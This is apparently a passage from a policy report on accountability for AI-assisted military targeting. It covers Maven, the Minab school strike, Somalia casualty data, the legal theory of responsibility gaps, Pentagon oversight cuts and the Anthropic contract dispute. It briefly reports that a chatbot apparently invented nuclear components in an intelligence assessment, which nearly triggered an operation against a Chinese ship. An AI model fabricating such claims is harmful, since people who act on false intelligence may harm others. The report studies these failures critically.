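Before the report came out, Central Command had already made the changes described in the last section, including Maven's new check for inconsistent intelligence, more public information and a tighter review before a strike. These changes match the reported causes fairly well. Public maps would have shown the school, and a recent image would have shown the fence.

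The new check also gives Maven a function that some staff reportedly thought it already had. Central Command has responded to overreliance on AI partly by using AI for another task. This is reasonable because people had about seven years to act on the analyst's note and didn't, and a computer can compare an old record with a public map in seconds, every night.

Maven can't correct the official database, so an analyst who notices a change still needs a reliable way to get it entered there. And if commanders did bypass warnings to act faster, they may bypass additional warnings too. Central Command could require anyone who overrides a warning to give their name and a reason, and require a second signature when the target is a building. The public descriptions of the changes don't mention such a rule.

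It could also test the new check. Staff could collect a few hundred sites known to have changed from military to civilian use, mix them with real military sites, and count how many of each the system flags. Testing it on the old Minab record alone would prove little, because the designers had that case in mind.

### The Chinese ship

The false report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship, described in the last section, is a useful comparison because somebody caught the error. CNN's September 2026 account of the incident relies on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

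Keating thinks this looks like a textbook example of automation bias, and it may well be, but there is little public evidence. The analyst could have believed the chatbot when it invented the nuclear components, which would be an error of commission. The analyst could also have given it a misleading document or asked a question that assumed the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. An investigator would need the analyst's exact questions and the chatbot's replies to decide how much of the fault was new.

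The mistake also differs from the one at Minab. The record of the school had once been accurate but became outdated, so checking dates might have exposed the error. The report on the ship appears to have been false from the start, and exposing that required someone to go back to the original evidence about the cargo. In both cases, several people seem to have handled an official-looking product without verifying its central claim.

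The person who stopped the operation may be the most useful witness. If an officer routinely compared the report with the underlying intelligence, the military should protect that routine and copy it elsewhere. If the truth came out through a chance remark, the safeguards failed much as they did at Minab, and the ship's crew were lucky. Near misses are therefore worth investigating. They are often more common than disasters, and people may speak more openly when nobody has died. Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses for decades.

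### Civilian harm in Somalia

A single disaster or near miss can't show whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous overall. Shabibi's Airwars analysis of Somalia, published jointly with The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, approaches this question by comparing civilian harm before and after Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's reporting. The rise in civilian harm mentioned in the last section comes from this comparison.

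The developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain is less likely to explain poor results there. But these were early models. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and people may have used the software there in ways that commanders elsewhere would not have allowed.

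The timing suggests a link but can't prove that Maven caused the increase. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, and the air campaign grew. More strikes would probably have killed more civilians with or without AI. Better reporting of deaths could also make the later years look worse.

Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes would not solve the problem, because the mix of targets may have changed too. The table shows an invented example.

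| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in the countryside | 40 | 40 |
| Civilian deaths in the countryside | 4 | 2 |
| Strikes in towns | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian deaths in towns | 10 | 32 |
| All civilian deaths | 14 | 34 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Deaths per strike rise by about half overall, although they fall both in the countryside (from 0.10 to 0.05) and in towns (from 1.0 to 0.8). The overall figure rises because a larger share of the strikes hit towns. With different numbers, a similar shift could hide the harm done by bad software.

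This wouldn't necessarily mean the AI played no part in the extra deaths. If commanders ordered more strikes in towns because the software had found more targets there, it contributed to those deaths even though each strike was safer. It may not have contributed if commanders ordered the strikes because the rules had changed. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and against similar targets. But they would need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon keeps that secret.

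### A death that nobody can attribute

The Pentagon may not always know either. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

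Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved. A military spokesperson first replied that an investigation had found "no indication" of its use at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. As Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) observes, the two answers seem to contradict each other. Both could be true if the investigators found no sign of AI because nobody had recorded its use, but then the first answer would be very weak evidence that AI was not used.

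This oversight is probably part of a pattern. Airwars has examined hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, including assessments from the more than 1,000 that The New York Times obtained, and says none explores the technology used to choose the target. The assessments mainly address whether the reported harm took place.

Even a clear answer about whether AI was involved would not have shown that it caused al-Rawi's death. Software may have identified the car correctly, and the mistake may have been firing when someone was standing beside it. By 2026, that question had become even less informative. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If the answer is nearly always yes, investigators need to know what the software contributed to each decision.

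### The records an investigation needs

A useful record lets an investigator rebuild the decision without relying on anyone's memory. For each nomination, it should include:

- the page as the reviewer saw it, with the software version, the confidence figure and any warnings;
- the source of each piece of evidence, with the date someone observed it as well as the date someone entered it;
- the items the reviewer opened, the time spent on each, and the number of other nominations waiting;
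- each warning that somebody dismissed, with that person's name and reason;
- the exact questions put to a language model, the documents it received and its answers;
- the final decision, including rejections and errors that staff caught before a strike.

At Minab, such records could show whether the people who approved the school as a target had seen a warning or opened a recent image. For the Chinese ship, they could show whether the nuclear components first appeared in the chatbot's reply or in a document the analyst supplied.

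The logs would need little storage. If each nomination took up 20 megabytes, 1,000 a day would come to 20 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Secrecy is a stronger objection, because an enemy who stole the logs would learn how American forces choose targets. The military could protect the logs as it already protects target folders and still give cleared investigators access. Those investigators should have their own copy, so that a command under investigation can't decide who reads it.

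The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars, which shows that labelling is practical. But a label at the top of a document can be lost when an analyst copies one paragraph into a briefing, and the next reader may mistake the AI's output for a colleague's conclusion. The software should attach the source to each claim and keep it attached when the claim moves between systems.

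Recording everything may also change how people behave. Reviewers who know the system counts the files they open may click through all of them without reading any, and "operational necessity" may become the standard reason they give for dismissing a warning. An investigator should therefore treat the log as evidence of what was on the screen and use it to rebuild the folder for reviewers who don't know the case.

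The force should also keep these records for at least as long as the target stays on the list, and for several years after any strike on it. The error at Minab began when the fence went up, no later than 2016, and the missed warning dates from 2019. If staff had deleted their logs after two years, an investigator in 2026 could not have found out who had reviewed the site in the meantime or why they had left the entry unchanged.

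## Deciding who is responsible

An investigation may establish that software recommended the wrong building, that a reviewer approved it and that a commander had allowed four minutes for the review. Someone still has to decide who should answer for the deaths. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible because the machine's behaviour comes between each person's choices and the result. With software like Maven, where a person formally approves each strike, the more likely danger is that the wrong person will be blamed.

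### The argument for a gap

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom we could hold responsible. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
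2. It may be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns may also do things its programmer could not have predicted.
3. It may be unfair to blame the commander, because the more freely the machine chooses, the less the commander's order determines what it does.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
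5. An autonomous weapon therefore leaves nobody to answer for its killings, and using one is wrong.

The argument depends mostly on its claims about the programmer and the commander, and those claims are weaker for decision-support software. Maven doesn't fire at anything, and an analyst who reads the target folder can stop the strike. But automation bias can restore part of the responsibility gap. Suppose the software labels a food bank as a drone workshop and a missile kills the people inside. Everyone involved may then have an excuse that is partly true: the developer says the manual warned about food banks, the reviewer says nobody could have caught the error in four minutes, and the commander says a trained officer approved the target.

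### Three replies

The most direct reply is that commanders accept the risk when they deploy a system. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and still answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow responds that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, does something like choosing where to strike. However, a commander can know that a system is unpredictable. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that if nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a particular setting, using it there is itself a culpable choice. On this view, a commander who uses software in a crowded town when it has been tested only in the desert can fairly be held responsible for its mistakes.

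A well-tested system may still fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) argues that the crucial question is whether the technology distributes the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. We accept that a sound bridge may collapse in an extraordinary storm without anyone being at fault. The comparison is imperfect because the people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, while a family living beside an enemy workshop never agreed to bear the risk of an attacker's software. That family might still prefer the software if it hits the wrong building less often than people do.

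In another reply, *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among decision-makers at different levels, so commanders, their superiors and others can each answer for their own part. This fits targeting, since many people shape a strike. But sharing responsibility only works if each person has a specific task. If five people are all supposed to "ensure accuracy", each can say that the others should have noticed the error.

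Some philosophers would instead have a senior person publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. The victims' families would then have someone to address, and that person would have a strong reason to ask about the system's testing. But the promise wouldn't make that person guilty of a crime, and it could become a way of paying someone to take the blame. The arrangement seems most useful for duties that don't depend on guilt, such as apologising, paying compensation and resigning.

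Filler goes further than these replies and argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. This claim is too strong for unforeseeable failures but mostly right about decision support, because an armed force chooses how many nominations each reviewer handles, what the screen shows and who signs for the result.

### The moral crumple zone

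Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made mistakes and received much of the blame, but a light on the control panel had misled them. The light showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

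The case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is harder to judge. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. She had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had also asked one person to sit for hours watching a machine that seldom needed her to intervene, a job that people do badly.

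A rule requiring human approval can create the same situation in targeting. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 30 wrong targets after a software upgrade. If tests had shown that reviewers usually miss that many at that workload, the result would have been much the same whoever was on shift. If one of those targets is a school, the log will show which officer clicked "approve". Punishing that officer would do nothing about the other 29 errors, and it would let the person who set the workload appear uninvolved. Filler calls people in the officer's position "liability-bearing bottlenecks" and warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance while their subordinates are held accountable.

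Reviewers can deserve blame too. A reviewer who has ten minutes and a recent image but approves in two seconds has failed at a job they could have done. The blind test described in the last section helps tell the cases apart. If most reviewers reject the target when given the same folder and the same time, it is fair to ask why this one approved it.

### War crimes and the mental state

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove what was in that person's mind. In the food bank example, the main possibilities are:

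- **Intent:** the reviewer knows the building is a food bank and approves the strike anyway.
- **Recklessness:** the reviewer sees a queue at the door, realises there is a serious risk that the building is civilian, and approves without checking.
- **Negligence:** the reviewer never opens the image, and so never notices a risk that a careful person would have seen.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians. It has no separate crime of failing to take precautions. Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the court's Elements of Crimes, explains in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that the drafters deliberately omitted such a crime because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment.

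Few people who use targeting software want to attack civilians, so most cases will depend on whether recklessness is enough for criminal responsibility. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons, Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, asked whether the war crime of attacking civilians covers people who knowingly take the risk that such a weapon will hit civilians, or requires something closer to a deliberate attack.

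The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that such rulings have made recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general. In Opinio Juris' *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020), he applied his view to the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 patients and staff. He concluded that the strike was not a war crime because recklessness was not enough and the attackers had not been reckless anyway. A Lawfare article on Minab argues the opposite, that individuals who acted recklessly enough may be guilty. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) proposes changing the law to establish responsibility for recklessness and reforming the system that produces such mistakes.

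Automation bias makes this dispute more important because it can mean that a reviewer was negligent rather than reckless. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a reviewer who trusts the software completely may never become aware of it. A reviewer who had doubts and suppressed them is therefore in more legal danger than one who had none.

A commander who has read that the unit's reviewers miss six errors in ten, and who then doubles their workload, knows about the danger even if the reviewers don't. This gives a cynical commander a reason not to measure the catch rate. A force could remove that temptation by making the measurement compulsory and treating failure to do it as an offence.

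American law may reach further than the Rome Statute. Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act makes some failures to take precautions criminal, because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule's list includes buildings devoted to religion, art, science and charity. It doesn't mention schools, though Rona thinks it covers them. A defendant would surely contest this, and would also argue that such an old and general phrase gives too little warning of what is criminal. Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under the present administration, but notes that a later administration could bring charges because no time limit applies where the crime caused death.

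### Commanders and military discipline

Under the Rome Statute's rule on command responsibility, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard helps prosecutors because a commander can't escape liability simply by avoiding bad news.

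But the rule requires a crime by a subordinate. If the reviewer was only negligent, there may be no war crime for which the commander can answer. The software can't take the reviewer's place, because it is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A reviewer's deference to the software can therefore protect commanders from liability. A prosecutor might do better to charge commanders for their own decisions. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the Minab strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out, since a person following orders is criminally liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful. He suggests that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth's attack on "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence, but only if someone shows that it led to changes that contributed to the strike.

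Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code, covers disobeying orders and neglecting duties. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) considers it a more realistic route than the Rome Statute because a prosecutor would need to show only that a duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it. Trusting the machine is a poor defence if the reviewer was ordered to open a recent image and didn't. If the order only required "appropriate judgment", the prosecutor would find it much harder to show what the reviewer had neglected.

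The moral crumple zone is also most dangerous here, because the easiest person to discipline is the one with the clearest duty, who is often the most junior. Someone who set an impossible timetable may have broken no specific order. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. It disciplined nobody for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021.

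Commanders can also lose their posts without any finding of guilt. Filler compares them to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when the crew causes a collision. The navy may remove her because she is responsible for building a crew that works safely without her. The same rule could apply to a commander whose reviewers approve almost everything. It would be fairer than blaming the last person to approve, and it would not require proving what anyone was thinking.

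### States and developers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. There is no need to prove who trusted the software, because the soldiers who used it acted for the state. But deference to the software can affect whether there was a violation. A state may argue that its forces took all feasible precautions and made an honest mistake, and a system's good record would support that argument. Evidence that operators rarely caught the system's errors, or of a decision never to measure how often they did, would weaken it.

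Finding a court is the harder problem. Rona lists UN inquiries, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice among the bodies that might deal with the school strike, but considers accountability unlikely. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, and the Court can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

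The same disaster shows how hard it is to sue a developer. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because the deaths resulted from combat. American law often also protects contractors who built equipment to the government's specifications and warned it of known dangers.

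Some protection from lawsuits is sensible because the military decides how to use the equipment, and companies that feared being sued after every strike might refuse to supply anything. But the protection also weakens an ordinary incentive to make products safer. Having a human reviewer helps the developer further, because its lawyers can say that a person made the decision. That defence would be much less convincing if the company had sold the software as a way of checking targets, or knew from tests that users seldom questioned it. A purchase contract could require the company to report known failures and pay for certain defects, whether or not victims win in court.

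### The UN finding on Minab

In its September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61), the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it properly. It treated the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the building's use as more than negligence, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

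CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out that "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the mission can't bring criminal cases. The mission also worked without American evidence. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

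Two specialists who might have welcomed the finding thought the mission had argued it poorly. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), on Opinio Juris, calls the war itself a crime of aggression and says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes in it, but rejects the mission's analysis of those crimes. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) is milder, saying the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

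In his March article, he thought the attack almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions, but saw only a possible case that it was indiscriminate. That charge normally applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, such as a force that shells a whole town. The missiles at Minab apparently struck the building that planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was. The mission therefore needed to explain why a failure to check made a precise attack indiscriminate. This is harder under Additional Protocol I, which treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knew it would cause excessive civilian harm. The Yugoslav tribunal's ruling in the Kupreškić case helps somewhat, because it linked the duty of precaution to the rule against attacking civilians.

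The mission also didn't establish who was aware of the risk. It attributed awareness to "the US", but a criminal court would need to find that a particular person was aware. If senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date, as CNN's sources alleged, they may have known about a substantial risk and taken it. If other staff believed that Maven would flag old records, they probably didn't know, and their failure looks more like negligence. Both accounts could be true of the same strike. The mission's case for recklessness would then be stronger against the people who dismissed a warning than against those who relied on Maven.

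If the United States did expect an Iranian commander to be at the site, it might reply that he could have left before anyone finished checking. That would help explain a hurried decision to launch, but not the failure to identify the building. Weeks earlier, staff could have established that it was a school without knowing where the commander was.

### The American response

The White House rejected the mission's report, according to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. American officials have repeatedly said that their forces follow the law of armed conflict and that an investigation is under way. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school, which denies intent but does not rule out recklessness. The mission found a second war crime, committed the same day, at the sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command had said in March that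 it had launched no strikes into the city.

The United States has not formally admitted responsibility for the school, though some writers, including Rona in March, have treated it as if it had. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) mentions a preliminary finding by military investigators, but neither that finding nor the president's remark addresses what the people who approved the target knew.

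Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is poorly suited to quickly telling the public whether an attack that killed civilians was legal. This is fair, since legality depends heavily on what the attackers knew at the time. But the mission reported more than six months after the strike, and by then much of the uncertainty came from the Pentagon's decision not to publish its evidence. If its records show that people checked the building carefully and had good reason to believe it was military, releasing even a summary would be the best answer to the charge of recklessness.

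### What a framework can settle in advance

Most of these legal problems are easier to solve before a strike than after. A framework can name the people who decide, state what they must verify and give them enough authority to do it. The table shows how a force might divide the work for a building like the suspected drone workshop.

| Person | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Making the required checks on this building | Time to make them, and the power to stop the nomination |
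| Commander | Approving the strike and setting the reviewers' workload | The unit's latest catch rate, and the power to add reviewers or shorten the list |
| Official who accepted the software | Deciding where forces may use it and on which targets | Test results for those conditions, and the power to suspend it |
| Owner of the target record | Correcting the entry when the building changes | Access to the official database, and a deadline |

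The last row matters because an analyst noticed the change at Minab in 2019 and nobody corrected the official entry. Blaming a reviewer in 2026 would not have held the people responsible for that failure to account. Naming several people also makes it harder to turn one of them into a crumple zone, but each job has to be distinct, or naming them will only spread the blame.

The duty to verify should be specific enough that everyone can tell whether a person has carried it out. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) treats this duty as the central legal issue for decision support. If an order says only to "exercise appropriate care", people can argue after every strike about what it required. A better order might require the reviewer to open an image taken within the past month, compare the building with a public map and find one source that doesn't depend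 on the software. Reviewers can work through a list of checks without thinking, so the order should also require them to return any nomination that shows signs of civilian use. Under such an order, a reviewer who trusted the software and skipped the checks would have broken a known duty, while one who was deceived despite making them would have a good defence.

Authority is the hardest of these to arrange, because it can make the commander lose time or targets. A reviewer who has four minutes for checks that take eight can't complete them, so the framework should let them refuse to sign. When lives depend on speed, the commander could still approve the strike without the full review, but would have to sign for it and record the reason. Commanders need the same protection from those above them. If a commander asks for ten more reviewers and headquarters refuses without lowering the daily quota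 of targets, the official who refused should sign for the unchecked nominations.

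## Making an armed force follow its own framework

A reviewer's right to refuse to sign has little effect if a commander can ignore it during a war. Most rules in a military AI framework are the armed force's own policy, so the people who must follow them can often change them. The United States has the fullest public record of attempts to hold a force to its framework, because auditors, judges and members of Congress all examined the Pentagon's handling of AI in 2026.

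### The office for responsible AI

In 2022 the Pentagon planned 64 tasks to put its five AI principles into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress.

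*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete by April 2026. The CDAO had approval for ten responsible-AI posts but had filled only three by February. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that one of the ten was for an AI ethicist, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while they reorganised the office. The number of unfinished tasks is a rough measure, since a missing leaflet counts as much as a missing test for target-recognition software. The staffing figure is more worrying, because the department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each person in post.

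The Pentagon also has a working council where its branches can solve shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the officials who ran it had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four branches told the auditors that during the gap they ran into problems they would have liked to work on together. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, so it could easily lapse again.

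The auditors also asked ten branches about one AI project each. Nine branches had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards them. But in four cases, respondents said that no requirements for the project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten projects can't represent all 378, but Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) points out that some of the ten involved target recognition. The Marine Corps also reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where targeting staff do much of their work.

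GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. It asked for a charter and for action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. That agreement may not lead to much, since GAO had asked in an earlier audit for a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce and was still waiting for an update in September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, also found that the CDAO was overdue with an AI policy, which left other offices unsure of the CDAO's responsibilities. Both watchdogs have usefully made these shortcomings public, but neither has the power to fill the staffing gaps.

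The CDAO's position in the hierarchy may matter more than its vacancies. It reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. In January 2026, Michael received orders to set up a board that can waive rules that slow AI down. He therefore oversees both the office that promotes the safeguards and the board that can waive them.

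### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, which helps commanders foresee and investigate harm to civilians, has reportedly fallen from 40 people to nine. US forces struck about 340 targets a day early in the war with Iran. If these staff had done nothing but review targets, the cut would have raised each person's daily load from eight or nine targets to about 38. Bloomberg partly attributed the missed check on the school at Minab to staff cuts.

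The Pentagon has not shown who took over the checks after the cuts. This weakens any argument that the separate specialists duplicated the work of commanders and military lawyers, who still have a duty to protect civilians.

Congress had tried to secure this work in 2022 by requiring the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but a law can require an office to exist without ensuring that it has enough staff. Cutting posts is probably the easiest way to weaken a safeguard, because it leaves too few people to carry out the rule without anyone having to repeal or waive it.

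### Speed as the measure of success

Pentagon head Pete Hegseth set new priorities in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gives the strategy's main principle as "speed wins". Officials must report monthly on how quickly they put AI into use. New commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion for future purchases.

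Michael's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and obstacles to sharing data. It doesn't abolish testing, but a project leader who finds a test inconvenient can now ask the board to waive it.

The department will apply the same priorities to funding, deciding which systems to keep mainly by how much people use them and what they contribute to the mission. A tool that warns reviewers about doubtful targets could do badly by these measures, since its best results come from preventing strikes. The strategy also calls for a funding review of exercises that make little use of AI, although reviewers need some practice without the software to notice when it is wrong.

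Hegseth has also redefined "responsible AI". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that it now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He added that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, although "equitable" is one of the five principles from 2020 and nobody has formally withdrawn it. His definition covers what a model produces and whether its use is legal, but not the person using it. So a system could meet the definition even if its reviewers approved everything it proposed.

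Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy never mentions ethical use but doesn't cancel the older policy on human involvement, so commanders may differ in how they interpret the two together. Under the strategy, the CDAO must bring existing AI guidance into line with it. The White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June, but the update doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has survived.

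### The case for moving fast

Hegseth argues that barriers to testing, contracting and sharing data are "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On this view, a slow approval can kill people just as a faulty system can, because soldiers fight with worse tools while they wait. The strategy also asserts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

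The strike at Minab supports part of this argument, because the analyst's 2019 note about the site never reached the official target database. The January strategy orders every branch to list its data and make it accessible, and anyone who refuses a request from the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days. If the Pentagon had required this seven years earlier, the people who chose the targets might have seen the note.

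Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how quickly a force would notice a mistake. In the earlier example of a software upgrade, reviewers approved 20 wrong targets per 1,000 nominations with the older model. With the newer one, they approved ten if they stayed alert and 30 if they relaxed. Suppose the force handles 1,000 nominations a day and needs 14 days to test the reviewers and the new model together. If the reviewers would have stayed alert, waiting leads to 140 extra wrong approvals. If they would have relaxed, skipping the test adds ten wrong approvals a day until somebody notices, or 900 if that takes 90 days.

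On these figures, the test reduces the expected number of wrong approvals if there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that reviewers will relax. But a unit that measures its catch rate every week and can return to the old model after seven days would add only 70 wrong approvals by skipping the test, even if reviewers relaxed. For that unit, it would be better to start using the new model at once unless the chance of reviewers relaxing was above two-thirds. The Pentagon's argument is therefore much stronger for a force that measures its reviewers' mistakes continuously. The strategy requires monthly reports on speed, but it does not require forces to report how many wrong recommendations people catch.

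### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract can also restrict how an armed force uses AI, if the supplier insists. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for purposes such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes documents from both sides.

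In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that the proposals were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its reasons were not purely technical. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

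The Pentagon saw this as a private company seeking a veto over military decisions. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, and that its terms restricted the department more than the law required. He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

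His doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer planning a raid could still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions.

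Anthropic answered some of this with evidence that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The Pentagon could correctly reply that tests won't reveal every way a new version might refuse an order, but that reply is hard to reconcile with a strategy that treats testing as an obstacle.

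On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but gave it until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make it supply the model without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

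The two limits would have done little about automation bias. A person approves each strike proposed through Maven, so the Maven work probably did not count as "lethal autonomous warfare" under the contract. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits in full, a reviewer could have kept approving each target nomination in two seconds.

### Two courts and two laws

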